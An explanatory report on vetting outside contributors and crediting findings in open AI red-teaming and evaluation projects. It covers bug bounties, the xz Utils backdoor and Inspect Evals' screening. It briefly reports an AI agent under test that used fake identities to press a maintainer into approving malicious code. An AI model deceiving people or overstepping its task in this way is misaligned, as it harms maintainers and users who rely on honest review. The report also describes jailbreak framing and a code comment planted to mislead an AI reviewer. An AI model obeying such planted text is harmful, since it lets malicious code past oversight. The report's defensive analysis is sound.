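# Vetting outside contributors and crediting their findings in open red-teaming and safety-evaluation projects

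## What outsiders contribute and what a project must check

An AI safety evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring method. Researchers use it to measure an AI model's abilities, such as breaking into a computer network, or its safety properties, such as refusing to help a poisoner. In red-teaming, which is less structured, people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave and record what worked. AI companies do a lot of both privately, with their own staff and hired specialists. Some projects instead work openly and accept tests, attacks and fault reports from strangers.

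Open projects accept outside contributions mainly because no single team knows enough. A general-purpose chatbot will answer questions on organic chemistry, Tamil grammar and Brazilian tax law, and its makers cannot check all of that themselves. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared system for reporting faults in AI products, adds that outsiders are independent of the developer and can get through more work, faster. But projects then receive many submissions of very uneven quality. Each submission comes from a contributor, meaning a person or group outside the project's own team, and goes to a maintainer, who has authority to accept, change or reject it. The risks the maintainer should consider depend on the kind of submission.

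### Five kinds of contribution

- A test item is one question or task, with its reference answer or scoring rule. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, gathered theirs from outside experts. Sending one takes no special access. The trouble lies in finding out whether the answer is right.
- The code of an evaluation is the program that puts the tasks to a model and marks the replies. Inspect Evals, a public collection from what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, invites such code. Allaire, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, gave the reason: organisations had each been building their own versions of the same benchmarks, with duplicated work and little peer review. Code runs on other people's machines, so a mistake or a trick in it reaches everyone who installs it.
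- An attack is a prompt or procedure that gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. People often call these jailbreaks. Unlike a bad exam question, a good attack is dangerous to have lying around.
- A flaw report concerns a deployed system, one that people already use. It need not involve an attacker. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, point to two cases in which lawyers gave courts briefs containing case law that a language model had made up. Users can come to harm while the maintainers are still deliberating.
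- A correction tells the project that an existing test is wrong: the reference answer is mistaken, say, or the scoring script fails good replies. Corrections are awkward because accepting one can change scores that are already public. And if the item belongs to a held-out set, which a project keeps private so that nobody can train a model on it, checking the correction may mean showing a stranger the secret material.

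Flaw reports and corrections both contain a finding, which is a claim that a system has a particular flaw or that a test item is wrong. An attack also contains a finding once its author specifies the model and the attack's effect on it.

### Access, correctness and authorship

For each submission, maintainers must decide whether they can trust the contributor with the access involved, whether the claim is correct, and whose work it is. The evidence for each decision comes from a different source, and a project can handle one well and another badly. Busy people treat all three as a single judgement about whether the submission is any good.

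In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student named Ines writes to a project that red-teams chatbots. She attaches a prompt that disguises a request for working malware as a translation exercise, and claims that it succeeds nine times in ten. She wants to try it on an unreleased model that the project can use, and to be credited for the result.

Suppose a contributor reports that an attack works nine times in ten, but her script counted every reply without an apology as a success, and the true rate is two in ten. The maintainers can manage her access well by confirming her identity, calling her supervisor and giving her a limited account that they can shut off. If they then publish her figure on the strength of her references, they have not checked whether it is correct.

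Suppose a project reruns a prompt submitted by Ines, an outside contributor, a hundred times, has two people read the replies, and publishes the right number under her name. But the prompt came from a labmate, who had shown it at a group meeting in the spring. Rerunning the prompt could not have revealed this, because the results don't depend on who wrote it.

The project team might instead get the number right and credit the labmate too. Pleased with everyone, they might then add Ines to the mailing list on which the held-out test items circulate, without having asked about her part-time job at a company that trains language models.

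Projects can easily confuse a contributor's reputation with the accuracy of a report. McGregor and his co-authors helped judge a public contest to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Spot checks showed that several submitters' arguments did not match their own data, and McGregor and colleagues recommend filtering future submissions by each person's past success. Past success is a sensible way to decide whom to read first, but it cannot establish that a new report is true, and filtering by it puts newcomers with real findings at a disadvantage.

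### Practices from older fields

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of defects, under published rules. In 1983 the software company Hunter & Ready advertised a Volkswagen Beetle as the prize for finding a bug in its operating system. According to Duo's *Lawyers Bugs and Money When Bug Bounties Went Boom*, few firms copied the idea until 1995, when Netscape offered cash and merchandise for security bugs in a test version of its web browser (on 10 October, according to a University of Fribourg chronology). Mozilla began offering $500 for a critical bug in 2004, and the Pentagon later adopted the practice. Some organisations don't pay for reports but offer recognition and some protection from legal action. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that, of 264 AI vendors, 40% ran a bounty, around 16% ran an unpaid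 programme, and 36% had no public channel for reports.

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, who confirms it and prepares a fix during an embargo. Both sides keep the details private until the embargo ends. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, credit the security community with about thirty years of this practice, and note that it also protects finders, who can show that they acted in good faith. Since 1999 the CVE programme has given publicly known software vulnerabilities standard identifiers, so people can tell when they are discussing the same defect. MITRE, which manages the programme, also handles disputes. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), by Householder, Wassermann and colleagues at Carnegie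 Mellon University, is a widely used handbook.

Code review is an older practice, in which one programmer proposes a change and another reads it, asks for repairs and only then accepts it into the shared version. IBM formalized this in the 1970s. In the 1990s, open-source projects such as the Linux kernel moved it onto public mailing lists, where a maintainer could accept a stranger's patch after seeing other people look for faults in it. Many projects now do the same through websites such as GitHub. Reviewers can often judge a change without knowing much about the person who proposed it. The version history keeps an author's name beside every accepted change, which makes some of the crediting automatic, but it may miss the person who had the idea if someone else wrote the code.

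*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, for a team that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour against a "blue team" representing the United States. In computer security, the term came to mean thinking through a system's weaknesses as an adversary would, whereas penetration testers actively try to break into the system. The 2023 US executive order on AI used it for almost any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and together with the developer. Feffer and his colleagues examined six AI exercises and found no common standard for reporting the results. Specific examples of harmful behaviour became public in only half of the cases. The name "red-teaming" therefore gives a project very little procedure to follow.

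### What is different about AI models

Bounties, disclosure and code review developed around ordinary software, which mostly responds to the same input in the same way, but language models usually choose their words partly by chance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers repeatedly sent a model the same harmful requests. The success rate was 100% when they counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, 50% when a second language model judged the answers, and 42% when people read them informally. A contributor who claims 100% and a maintainer who finds 42% may therefore both be reporting their measurements accurately. A single refusal also doesn't show that the model is safe, since a harmful answer may appear on a later try.

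The results of automated attacks also vary by chance. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran the same automated jailbreak search three times against the same undefended model, changing only the random starting point, and recorded which harmful requests got through each time. The average correlation between runs was 0.62, where 1 means the lists match perfectly and 0 means no association. Grading the same replies twice gave a correlation of 0.93, so most of the disagreement between runs came from the search and only a little from the grading.

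By contrast, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that randomness is usually negligible for models running on the researchers' own machines, and shifts overall success rates by at most 1% to 3% for some others. The results most likely differ because an overall rate can hold steady while the particular requests behind it change, and because replaying a finished prompt leaves less to chance than searching for a new one. Maintainers would benefit from asking for the finished prompts and settings as well as a description of the method. Even with these, an attack may no longer work by the time they test it. The same work found that the success rate of one published attack on OpenAI's GPT models had dropped to about 5% in a June 2024 test, probably because of safety patches. Users of a commercial service often cannot see which model version they are using, so failing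 to reproduce an attack this week is weak evidence that it failed last week.

A conventional vulnerability usually comes from a coding error that a programmer can correct, but Cattell and colleagues explain that the remedy for a flaw in a model may be retraining, a different architecture or a narrower statement of what the model is for. At the DEF CON contest, one participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and the judges responded by changing the model's documentation to rule out that use. While processing reports, the judges also discovered that a separate safety filter was more permissive than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. Participants could not see this arrangement, and a successful jailbreak might have been due to the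 model, the filter or the connection between them.

Without a definite thing to repair, a project also has trouble deciding when two reports are duplicates, meaning that one adds nothing to the other. Most engineers will call two crashes in a program the same bug if one correction stops both. But suppose one contributor hides a forbidden request in a bedtime story and another hides it in a film script. Retraining might stop both attacks, or only the bedtime story. Comparing which requests each attack gets through does not show whether they are duplicates either, because the same automated search produces different lists when run twice.

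A project can't always be sure of the right answer. Perhaps only a few dozen people can check a test item on an obscure point of algebraic geometry, and when a strong model disagrees with the reference answer, the contributor may have made the mistake. Safety judgements can be uncertain for other reasons. The judges at DEF CON found that whether a reply was harmful sometimes depended on what the user wanted it for, and that laws and taboos vary between countries.

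### Flaw, hazard, incident and vulnerability

People who report problems with AI systems come from safety engineering, computer security and academic research, and they use terms with overlapping meanings. Longpre and his co-authors define four of these terms, paraphrased here with invented examples.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that make it possible to breach a policy, written or unwritten, on safety, security or other unwanted effects of using the system | A children's homework helper will discuss how to buy drugs |
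| Incident | An event in the real world that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy | A child follows the helper's advice and ends up in hospital |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident; the usual word among safety engineers | The helper guesses at medicine doses when it does not know them |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident; the usual word among security professionals for threats to software | Text hidden in a web page makes the helper reveal a child's address |

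"Hazard" and "vulnerability" have the same definition and differ only in who uses the term. In practice, Longpre and colleagues separate them by requiring people who file a report through their system to state whether someone with bad intent could exploit the flaw. "Flaw" is the broadest of the four terms and covers problems whether or not they involve an attacker or have caused harm so far.

Other definitions cover different problems, and the choice of definition affects contributors. The CVE programme reserves "vulnerability" for weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, which excludes a model that is merely biased. Cattell and his co-authors define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. By that definition, OLMo's legal advice was a flaw under the original documentation, but it became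 much harder to call one after the judges edited the documentation, even though the model had not changed. Under the broader definition, which includes unwritten policies, the contributor could still argue that the advice was a flaw.

A company may also decline to accept a correct finding. Piao and colleagues found 11 mentions of jailbreaks in vendors' policies, and only three of the 11 described jailbreaks as eligible. Google excluded them partly on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

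### The kind of evidence available

Most of the evidence on how to run such a process comes from projects' own rules, audits of those rules, and case reports. Rules show what a project promises. Piao and his co-authors found that 18% of the vendors they examined mention AI risks in their disclosure policies, but a policy does not show how a vendor handles the reports it receives. *To Err is AI* gives far more detail, but it covers only two days, one model and 200 reports, and was written by people who helped run the judging. The study of six red-teaming exercises relied on what companies had chosen to make public.

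There are few controlled studies, such as ones where two groups of reviewers handle the same submissions under different rules. Longpre and his co-authors compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts before building their own, but they left measuring its effects on the number of reports and the speed of handling them to future research. They cite work on ordinary software which found that disclosure by outsiders made companies release patches much faster. It is unclear how far that result applies to AI models, because many AI flaws have no patch.

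## Deciding who may contribute

Projects ask almost nothing of some contributors and a good deal of others, depending on whether a maintainer can check what they submit. She can check a correction to an exam answer by working through the problem, without knowing who sent it. When a stranger asks for an account on an unreleased model, she has nothing comparable to check, and she can't tell from his conduct whether he deserved access until he has already had it.

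### Ways in, from open to closed

In *How to Contribute to this Project*, the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities, invites anyone with a GitHub account to propose changes to its trust and safety project, and people without one to send an email. Only those who want to join the working group have to fill in a form. Open entry makes it easy for newcomers to contribute, but it keeps nobody out, so the maintainers have to read everything and rely on review to stop bad material.

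A project can also recommend qualifications and let people decide for themselves whether to contribute. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which built Humanity's Last Exam with the company Scale AI, did this when it asked the public for questions. CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* strongly encouraged question-writers to have at least five years in a technical industry job, or to be doctoral students or above, because undergraduates' questions had tended to be too easy. The call doesn't mention checking these qualifications. Such advice takes little work to give and probably saves some people wasted effort, but anyone attracted by the $500,000 prize pool could ignore it, and a gifted undergraduate might be put off. CAIS also barred questions on virology, cyberweapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. This gave it much less reason to investigate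 contributors, but it also means the exam doesn't test those subjects.

Inspect Evals takes on some new contributors in supervised groups. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week cohorts in which one technical project manager oversees 5 to 10 volunteer engineers. After an onboarding week, each volunteer writes a plan covering the evaluation's scope, method, scoring and verification. The manager and another volunteer review the plan before any coding starts, and later review the draft code. Volunteers also work in pairs to test each other's evaluations on part of the data. Programmers who prefer to work alone can follow a written guide, get answers to their questions and have their code reviewed.

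Reviewing the plan first catches misunderstandings while they are easy to fix. A volunteer who has misread how a benchmark marks partial answers can rewrite a paragraph instead of throwing away three weeks of programming. The manager also sees how each person works, which is hard to learn from an application form. But every handful of volunteers takes up a manager's time, and the project needed a grant from the funder Open Philanthropy to coordinate the cohorts. Abbas and colleagues conclude that cohorts let the collection grow without losing quality. However, they maintain the collection themselves and don't compare the cohorts' work with that of people who contributed alone.

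Other projects select people before giving them any work. When OpenAI (2023) advertised its Red Teaming Network, it asked for experts in fields from chemistry to child safety, and did not require experience with AI. Its criteria included demonstrated expertise, no conflicts of interest, fluency in more than one language, and a spread of backgrounds and countries. OpenAI then chose members for particular projects, paid them, and usually bound them to confidentiality. A member might work only 5 to 10 hours in a year. Selection can fill gaps that open entry leaves, because a project can look for the specific expertise it needs, such as a Tamil-speaking paediatrician. But OpenAI chose the people who tested its own products, and applications for that round closed on 1 December 2023.

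Biology bounties have the strictest entry requirements. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its bounty for biology jailbreaks an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It pays for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a set of forbidden questions. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, must already have a ChatGPT account, and sign a confidentiality agreement if accepted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, also invited a vetted list of trusted biology red-teamers. The application form for an earlier round asked for a brief track record (OpenAI, 2025).

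Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) works similarly. Applicants fill in a form, and those accepted get an invitation through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for other organizations. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and can earn up to $35,000 per jailbreak. They get free access to a test model and the list of harmful biological questions they must get it to answer. Anthropic has reason to keep that list from the general public, but restricting entry also limits the demands on staff time. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic said it invited only selected people so that staff could reply to them promptly.

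A company can run public and private programs at the same time. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent. It excluded jailbreaks from the bounty and referred people interested in them to its private campaigns.

### What each check detects

Neither company's published rules for its biology bounty mention checking applicants' identity documents, ages or sanctions status. The companies, or the platforms that run the bounties for them, may make these checks when they admit or pay someone. Anyone judging such a programme would need to ask, because an application requirement alone doesn't show which checks are made.

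| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One person behind several accounts; a banned contributor who comes back; someone posing as a known expert | A real person with bad intentions; a good forgery |
| Expertise | Applicants who can't tell a correct answer from a plausible one | Careless experts; able people without credentials |
| Track record | Habitual sloppiness; earlier breaches of the rules | Talented newcomers; anyone who behaves well until the access is worth abusing |
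| Conflict of interest | A question-writer employed by a company whose model the test will rank | Interests that people conceal, or acquire after joining |
| Age | Applicants too young to make a binding agreement or to see disturbing material | False birth dates |
| Sanctions | People and organisations that the project may not legally pay or supply | Aliases and go-betweens; name searches also flag innocent people |

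A project learns little from these checks if it takes the answers from the applicant alone. An email from a university address shows that the sender controls the address, but not that she works on what she claims. A maintainer who wants to confirm her work should find her department's telephone number independently instead of using the one on the form.

Conflicts of interest are the hardest to handle by exclusion. OpenAI listed "no conflicts of interest" among its criteria for the Red Teaming Network but did not define the phrase. A strict reading would exclude many of the people best able to help, since experts consult, hold shares and apply for jobs. It makes more sense to require people to declare their interests every year and to restrict what each person sees. Ines, the doctoral student in the earlier example, could declare her part-time job and still send in attacks, as long as she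 never received the held-out test items.

### Contributors who use pseudonyms

Some people have good reasons to hide their names. An employee may have found a flaw in her own company's product, or a researcher may fear that a developer will close his account. A project that insists on legal names will lose some of their reports, and the names would seldom help a reviewer check the rest. Public credit doesn't require a legal name. Under its policy on numbering software vulnerabilities, OpenAI will credit a reporter by name or alias.

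The case against pseudonyms is that they limit what a project can do when something goes wrong. If the project bans an account, the same person can open another the next day. It can't look into conflicts of interest, and a confidentiality agreement with an unknown person is almost impossible to enforce. Three pseudonymous contributors who agree with one another may also be the same person.

These objections matter much less when someone is correcting an exam answer than when someone wants access to dangerous material. For sensitive work, one trusted party can hold the contributor's real name while everyone else sees an alias. This protects an employee from her boss as long as the record stays secret, so the project should tell her who holds it and when they would disclose it. The project shouldn't expect a ban on pseudonyms to stop an impostor, who can invent an ordinary-looking name.

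### A good record: xz Utils

Somebody using the name Jia Tan gained the trust of Lasse Collin, the maintainer of xz Utils, a set of data-compression tools included in many Linux systems. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened from public messages and code records. Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021 and went on sending useful ones. From April 2022 two other accounts, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. By the end of June he was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Many of the email addresses used in the campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so somebody probably created them to pressure Collin.

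By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could make changes directly to the project, and The Intercept (2024) reported that a co-maintainer's changes did not need approval. In February 2024, after almost fourteen months of ordinary work, Jia Tan added a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on some Linux machines without logging in.

Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered the xz backdoor because his computer was slow. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) described remote logins that used too much processor time and errors from a tool that looks for memory faults. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He first suspected that one Linux distribution's copy of xz had been compromised, then traced the problem to xz itself and published a warning on 29 March 2024.

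Collin later reviewed Jia Tan's changes one by one. His notes on the website of the Tukaani Project, the home of xz, mark most of them as sound, sometimes after small repairs. Writing under his online name, Larhzu (2024), he said he would have had to drop eight commits to remove the malicious files from the main history. Someone who carefully examined Jia Tan's record in 2022 would therefore have found a competent and patient contributor. Past work is decent evidence of skill but weak evidence of how someone will behave once they have more power, and an attacker who wants that power has every reason to do good work first.

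The project recovered partly because Collin alone controlled its main website and a separate copy of the code. Jia Tan, the attacker, had access only to what the project kept on GitHub, including one section of the website. After the backdoor was discovered, Collin removed the web address that Jia Tan had controlled, stopped forwarding the project's email to Jia Tan, and moved xz back to the site he ran. GitHub suspended both their accounts and restored Collin's a few days later. Collin published clean versions on 29 May 2024 and, according to *XZ 5.6.2 Released With The Frightening Backdoor Removed* (Larabel, 2024), announced the same day that Sam James had become a supporting maintainer.

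Requiring a second person to approve every change, however senior its author, would have made the attack harder but perhaps not impossible. Collin was the only other maintainer and had little time, and Jia Tan hid much of the malicious code in test files of a kind that reviewers seldom read closely. A project that depends on one exhausted person needs another reviewer as well as an approval rule, and it shouldn't let strangers rush its choice of reviewer.

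### Deception by real researchers and by an AI agent

The University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits" show that genuine credentials don't settle whether to accept a contributor either. (A commit is a recorded change to a program.) In 2020, researchers at the university used invented names to send a handful of patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The patches were meant to look like small repairs while introducing security weaknesses, to test whether reviewers would notice. The researchers had not asked the maintainers for permission.

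The row broke out in April 2021, after a student from the same research group sent some poor patches and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, suspected another experiment. He announced that he would refuse contributions from the university and began removing its earlier ones. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Kernel developers re-examined several hundred of the university's past patches and found the great majority sound, and the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board concluded that none of the deliberately faulty patches had entered the kernel. The board asked the university to have an experienced developer check patches before sending them. The kernel's guidelines now tell researchers to get developers' consent before experimenting on them.

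An identity check might have exposed the invented names, but the researchers would have passed almost any test of identity, affiliation or expertise under their own names. The ban fell on everyone at the university, including people whose patches were fine. It gave Kroah-Hartman time to find out what had happened, which is a fair use of a ban, but it would have been a poor lasting judgement on individuals.

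AI safety projects should expect similar experiments, because they attract people who enjoy testing defences. A penetration tester normally gets written permission from someone in the target organisation before starting. A project can ask the same of anyone who wants to test its review process, and name one maintainer who can approve the test without warning the others.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) disclosed that an AI agent under test had used fake identities to press a real open-source maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. Whoever ran the campaign against Collin had to keep up several fake identities for weeks. If software can do that work, many unfamiliar accounts making the same request are even weaker evidence of what a community wants.

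### Matching the checks to the access

How thoroughly a project checks contributors should depend mainly on what it gives them, and much less on what they send. A person who reports a dangerous jailbreak already knows it, so refusing her report until she proves her identity doesn't keep that knowledge from her. The maintainers need a secure way to receive the report and a limit on who reads it. Checks on the sender become important if the maintainers want to send her other people's attacks in return.

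Someone contributing a harmless test item usually needs to provide only a contact address, a statement that the work is their own, and a declaration of any job with a model developer. If there is prize money, it makes sense to check age and sanctions too. An expert in the field will learn more from reading the item than from reading the contributor's CV. Code needs more caution, but review and automated tests can provide much of it. Newcomers can earn trust through supervised work or through an existing member who vouches for them, as long as that trust gets them faster attention and doesn't exempt them from review.

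A project that shares dangerous information, such as a set of questions about biological weapons, should confirm each applicant's identity, affiliation and relevant expertise from sources outside the application. It should also record the applicant's interests, age and any sanctions, and require a signed confidentiality agreement. Even together, these steps can't detect a well-qualified person who means harm, so the project should also give each contributor only the material needed for the task, record its use, and set a date on which access ends.

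The same limits are appropriate for people with privileged access, such as the right to change code or see held-out test items, regardless of seniority. In the xz case, the danger came from a contributor who had already become a maintainer, so a check only at first entry would have come far too early.

A project can often avoid giving a contributor access by running the test itself. A maintainer can run Ines's prompt on the unreleased model and send her the success rate, so she never needs an account. This works badly if she has to adjust the prompt after each reply, because every round would take a maintainer's time. A temporary account, with the checks it requires, may then be less work.

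### Safe harbour and independent vetting

Many outside testers skip any application process and probe the product through an ordinary subscription, often in ways its terms of service forbid. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue these testers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and within stated rules.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would protect researchers from legal action if they followed its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect their accounts from moderation and suspension. Researchers need both because an automatic filter could close their accounts and end a study even if the company kept its promise not to sue.

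According to Longpre and colleagues, companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They describe researchers who, fearing the consequences, chose to study milder attacks or shared findings only with close contacts. Much of this comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

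The technical promise requires somebody to decide which accounts belong to researchers, because a researcher testing whether a model will help a poisoner types much the same words as a poisoner. If the developer decides, it can favour people whose conclusions it expects to like. Longpre and his co-authors report a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's access programmes, while applicants without connections might hear nothing. They therefore propose that developers let trusted universities or nonprofits authorise the accounts. Alternatively, a developer could keep that power and give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

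There are reasonable objections to using outside vetters. A university has an interest in approving its own staff and may also take money from the developer. Independent researchers have no institution to approve them, so they could end up worse off than they are now. An account exempt from suspension would also be a target for theft. The developer would usually be the first to see the theft in its logs, and would need to act before a university committee could meet.

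Splitting the decision can reduce these difficulties. An outside body could choose the researchers and hear their appeals, while the developer kept the power to pause an account for a few days if it saw signs of serious harm. Nonprofits could vet people who have no university post. The outside body would still need money and staff, and someone would have to decide who was responsible if it approved the wrong person. The case for independent vetting seems strong for research into bias or bad advice, where a wrongly approved account can do limited damage. It is weaker for research into biological weapons, where one bad approval could have serious consequences and few universities could judge the risk.

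Developers have adopted part of the proposal. By July 2024 OpenAI promised safe harbour on its Bugcrowd bounty page for research on model behaviour that followed its policy, although it sent those reports to a separate form and offered no bounty for them. Anthropic gives participants in its biology bounty free access for authorised testing, which should spare them some of the trouble of using an ordinary account. But both companies still choose the participants in their biology programmes themselves. Anthropic also forbids participants to publish a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem, so they have safer access, but less independence than Longpre and his co-authors wanted.

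## Screening submitted code and data for tampering and leaks

A contributor who passes every identity and expertise check can still submit a program that steals passwords, or test answers that a model developer has already seen. Maintainers therefore have to screen the material as well as the person. Inspect Evals, the public collection of evaluations, publishes its screening rules in unusual detail and changed them substantially in 2026.

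### Why Inspect Evals stopped taking code

Until the spring of 2026, contributors sent Inspect Evals whole programs, which the maintainers reviewed and added to one shared package. The collection began in May 2024 as a handful of examples and grew to more than 120 evaluations. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons this arrangement became unmanageable. First, an evaluation's scores are comparable over time only if the software libraries it uses stay the same. A single package can't meet this requirement when one evaluation needs an old version of a library and another needs the new one. Second, users wanted reliable evaluations, which required long reviews that put contributors off.

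On 8 May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Contributors now keep the code in their own public repository, an online store of files with a history of every change, and send the project a short text file that points to it. These files make up the Inspect Evals Register. The maintainers cite Helm, a tool for installing server software, which replaced its shared collection with a central index of outside repositories after that collection grew too large too.

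Under the new arrangement, users install each evaluation separately, so a faulty one can't break the others. But users also have to judge more for themselves, because most quality tests no longer block a submission. Users can instead consult the test results when choosing an evaluation.

By the release of *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) on 23 November, Generality Labs, the London nonprofit that now maintains the collection, had tightened its rules for the code it still holds and was accepting changes only from pre-approved contributors. Anyone else who finds a fault describes it and uploads logs of test runs that demonstrate it.

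### The automatic checks

To join the register, a contributor opens a pull request, which is a request that the maintainers accept a proposed change. A program then makes five checks:

1. Size: one request may add at most ten entries. This limit applies while the register is in its trial phase.
2. Schema: the file must contain the required fields, each with the right type of content.
3. Repository access: the address must lead to a public repository on GitHub, so that anyone can read the code.
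4. Commit pinning: the file must give the full 40-character identifier of a commit that exists in that repository.
5. Duplicates: neither the entry's name nor its task names may match existing ones. Otherwise a user who asked for a familiar benchmark might run somebody else's code.

Nobody can waive these checks. Each has a yes-or-no answer, so a contributor who fails one corrects the file and the program checks it again. The checks are also easy to pass, and a repository containing malware could pass all five if its owner filled in the form properly.

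### What a pinned commit guarantees

Git, the software that records each version of the code, calculates a commit's identifier from the contents of the files and their history, so changing a single character changes the identifier. Unless someone has deliberately engineered two versions with the same identifier, everyone who downloads the pinned commit gets the same files that the reviewers could read. A label such as "main" doesn't guarantee this, because the owner can move it to new code after the review. When the author improves the evaluation, the register keeps pointing to the old commit until someone requests an update.

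Pinning keeps files from changing, but it doesn't make them safe. A pin to a backdoored release of xz Utils would have delivered the same backdoor to every user. Pinned code can also download other files when it runs, such as a dataset from a website. If the dataset's owner later changes the answers, the scores will change while the identifier stays the same. Inspect Evals asks contributors to pin these outside files too, but its published list of checks doesn't include one for this. A pin also stops working if the owner deletes the repository, so a project that depends on an evaluation should keep its own copy.

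In *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, Black, Arbeid and colleagues set stricter terms for evaluations that outsiders submit to the UK institute's own test suite. They tell contributors to pin the versions of every library and all the software inside the test environment, and suggest replacing live websites with fixed copies.

### Review by an AI model

After the automatic checks, Claude, Anthropic's language model, reviews any request that adds an entry or changes an entry's repository, commit, tasks, title or description. It checks that each listed task exists and has a dataset and a scoring method, and that the description matches what the code does. For security, it looks for cryptocurrency mining, credential theft, arbitrary system commands, and settings that would let a tested model's code run directly on the user's machine. It also points out similar evaluations, but only as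 a warning.

If the review finds a fault, a comment blocks the request, and security problems get a separate label. The contributor can fix the code and try again, or type "/appeal" to alert the maintainers on Slack if they think the block is a mistake. A maintainer can also waive the block by posting an override.

Some override of this kind is necessary, since a legitimate test of hacking skill will contain things that look alarming. But it also gives an attacker a reason to steal a maintainer's account or earn maintainer status. Inspect Evals' guide does not require a second maintainer to approve a security override or anyone to explain it, though both rules would be easy to add.

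Another gap in the rules is that a request skips the AI review if it changes only an entry's published results or only the names of its maintainers. A contributor could raise one company's reported score and face only the format checks, unless the person handling the request noticed. That person contacts everyone listed as a maintainer of the outside repository before accepting a request, which should help to stop people registering other people's work, but the contributor supplies the list.

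An AI reviewer can also miss harmful code that sits outside the files it reads, in a library or a downloaded dataset. It may not recognise code that stays harmless until a certain date, or a scoring rule with a small error that only a specialist would notice. Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a set of instructions for AI coding agents, includes a similar warning that automated analysis of test runs is faster than reading them but may miss subtle problems.

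A contributor could also write code to mislead the reviewer. A language model receives both its instructions and the material under review as text, and can confuse the two. For example, a file that sends data to an unknown server might include a comment saying that the maintainers have already approved the connection. A human reviewer would probably ask who approved it, but a model might accept the comment as fact. Inspect Evals' guide gives no figures on how often the review misses planted faults, so a pass is fairly weak evidence that code is safe. A project could measure this rate itself by submitting programs with known faults.

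It is also sensible to limit what an automated reviewer could do if it were deceived. The process that runs it doesn't need passwords or permission to accept submissions. It shouldn't execute the submitted code either, though this is easy to allow by accident. For example, Inspect Evals recommends settings that let contributors' coding agents run only certain commands unsupervised, but one of those commands starts the test suite. If a stranger wrote the tests, the agent will run the stranger's code.

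Conventional scanners are useful for screening submissions because persuasive comments don't affect them. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, the project scans the files that control its automatic jobs and treats any security finding the maintainers have not waived as a failure. Those files need special attention because the jobs may run with the project's permissions.

### Running a contributed evaluation

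A user who picks an evaluation from the register copies the repository, installs the libraries it needs and starts the program. The user's machine then runs both the contributor's code and any code the tested model writes while attempting the task. A sandbox, a closed-off environment for running untrusted code, usually holds only the model's code. The contributor's program sets up the task and marks the answers from outside the sandbox, with access to everything the user can access. An unfamiliar evaluation is safer to run on a disposable machine with no personal files, using a model account with a low spending limit.

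Sandboxes also need maintenance. UK AISI's changelog for Inspect, the framework underneath these evaluations, lists a fix to sandbox file permissions and another that prevents a tested agent's commands from bypassing the recording of its actions. It also lists a fix for a flaw through which Inspect could import files named in a log when someone edited or recovered that log. Maintainers who invite strangers to upload logs should therefore treat those logs as cautiously as code.

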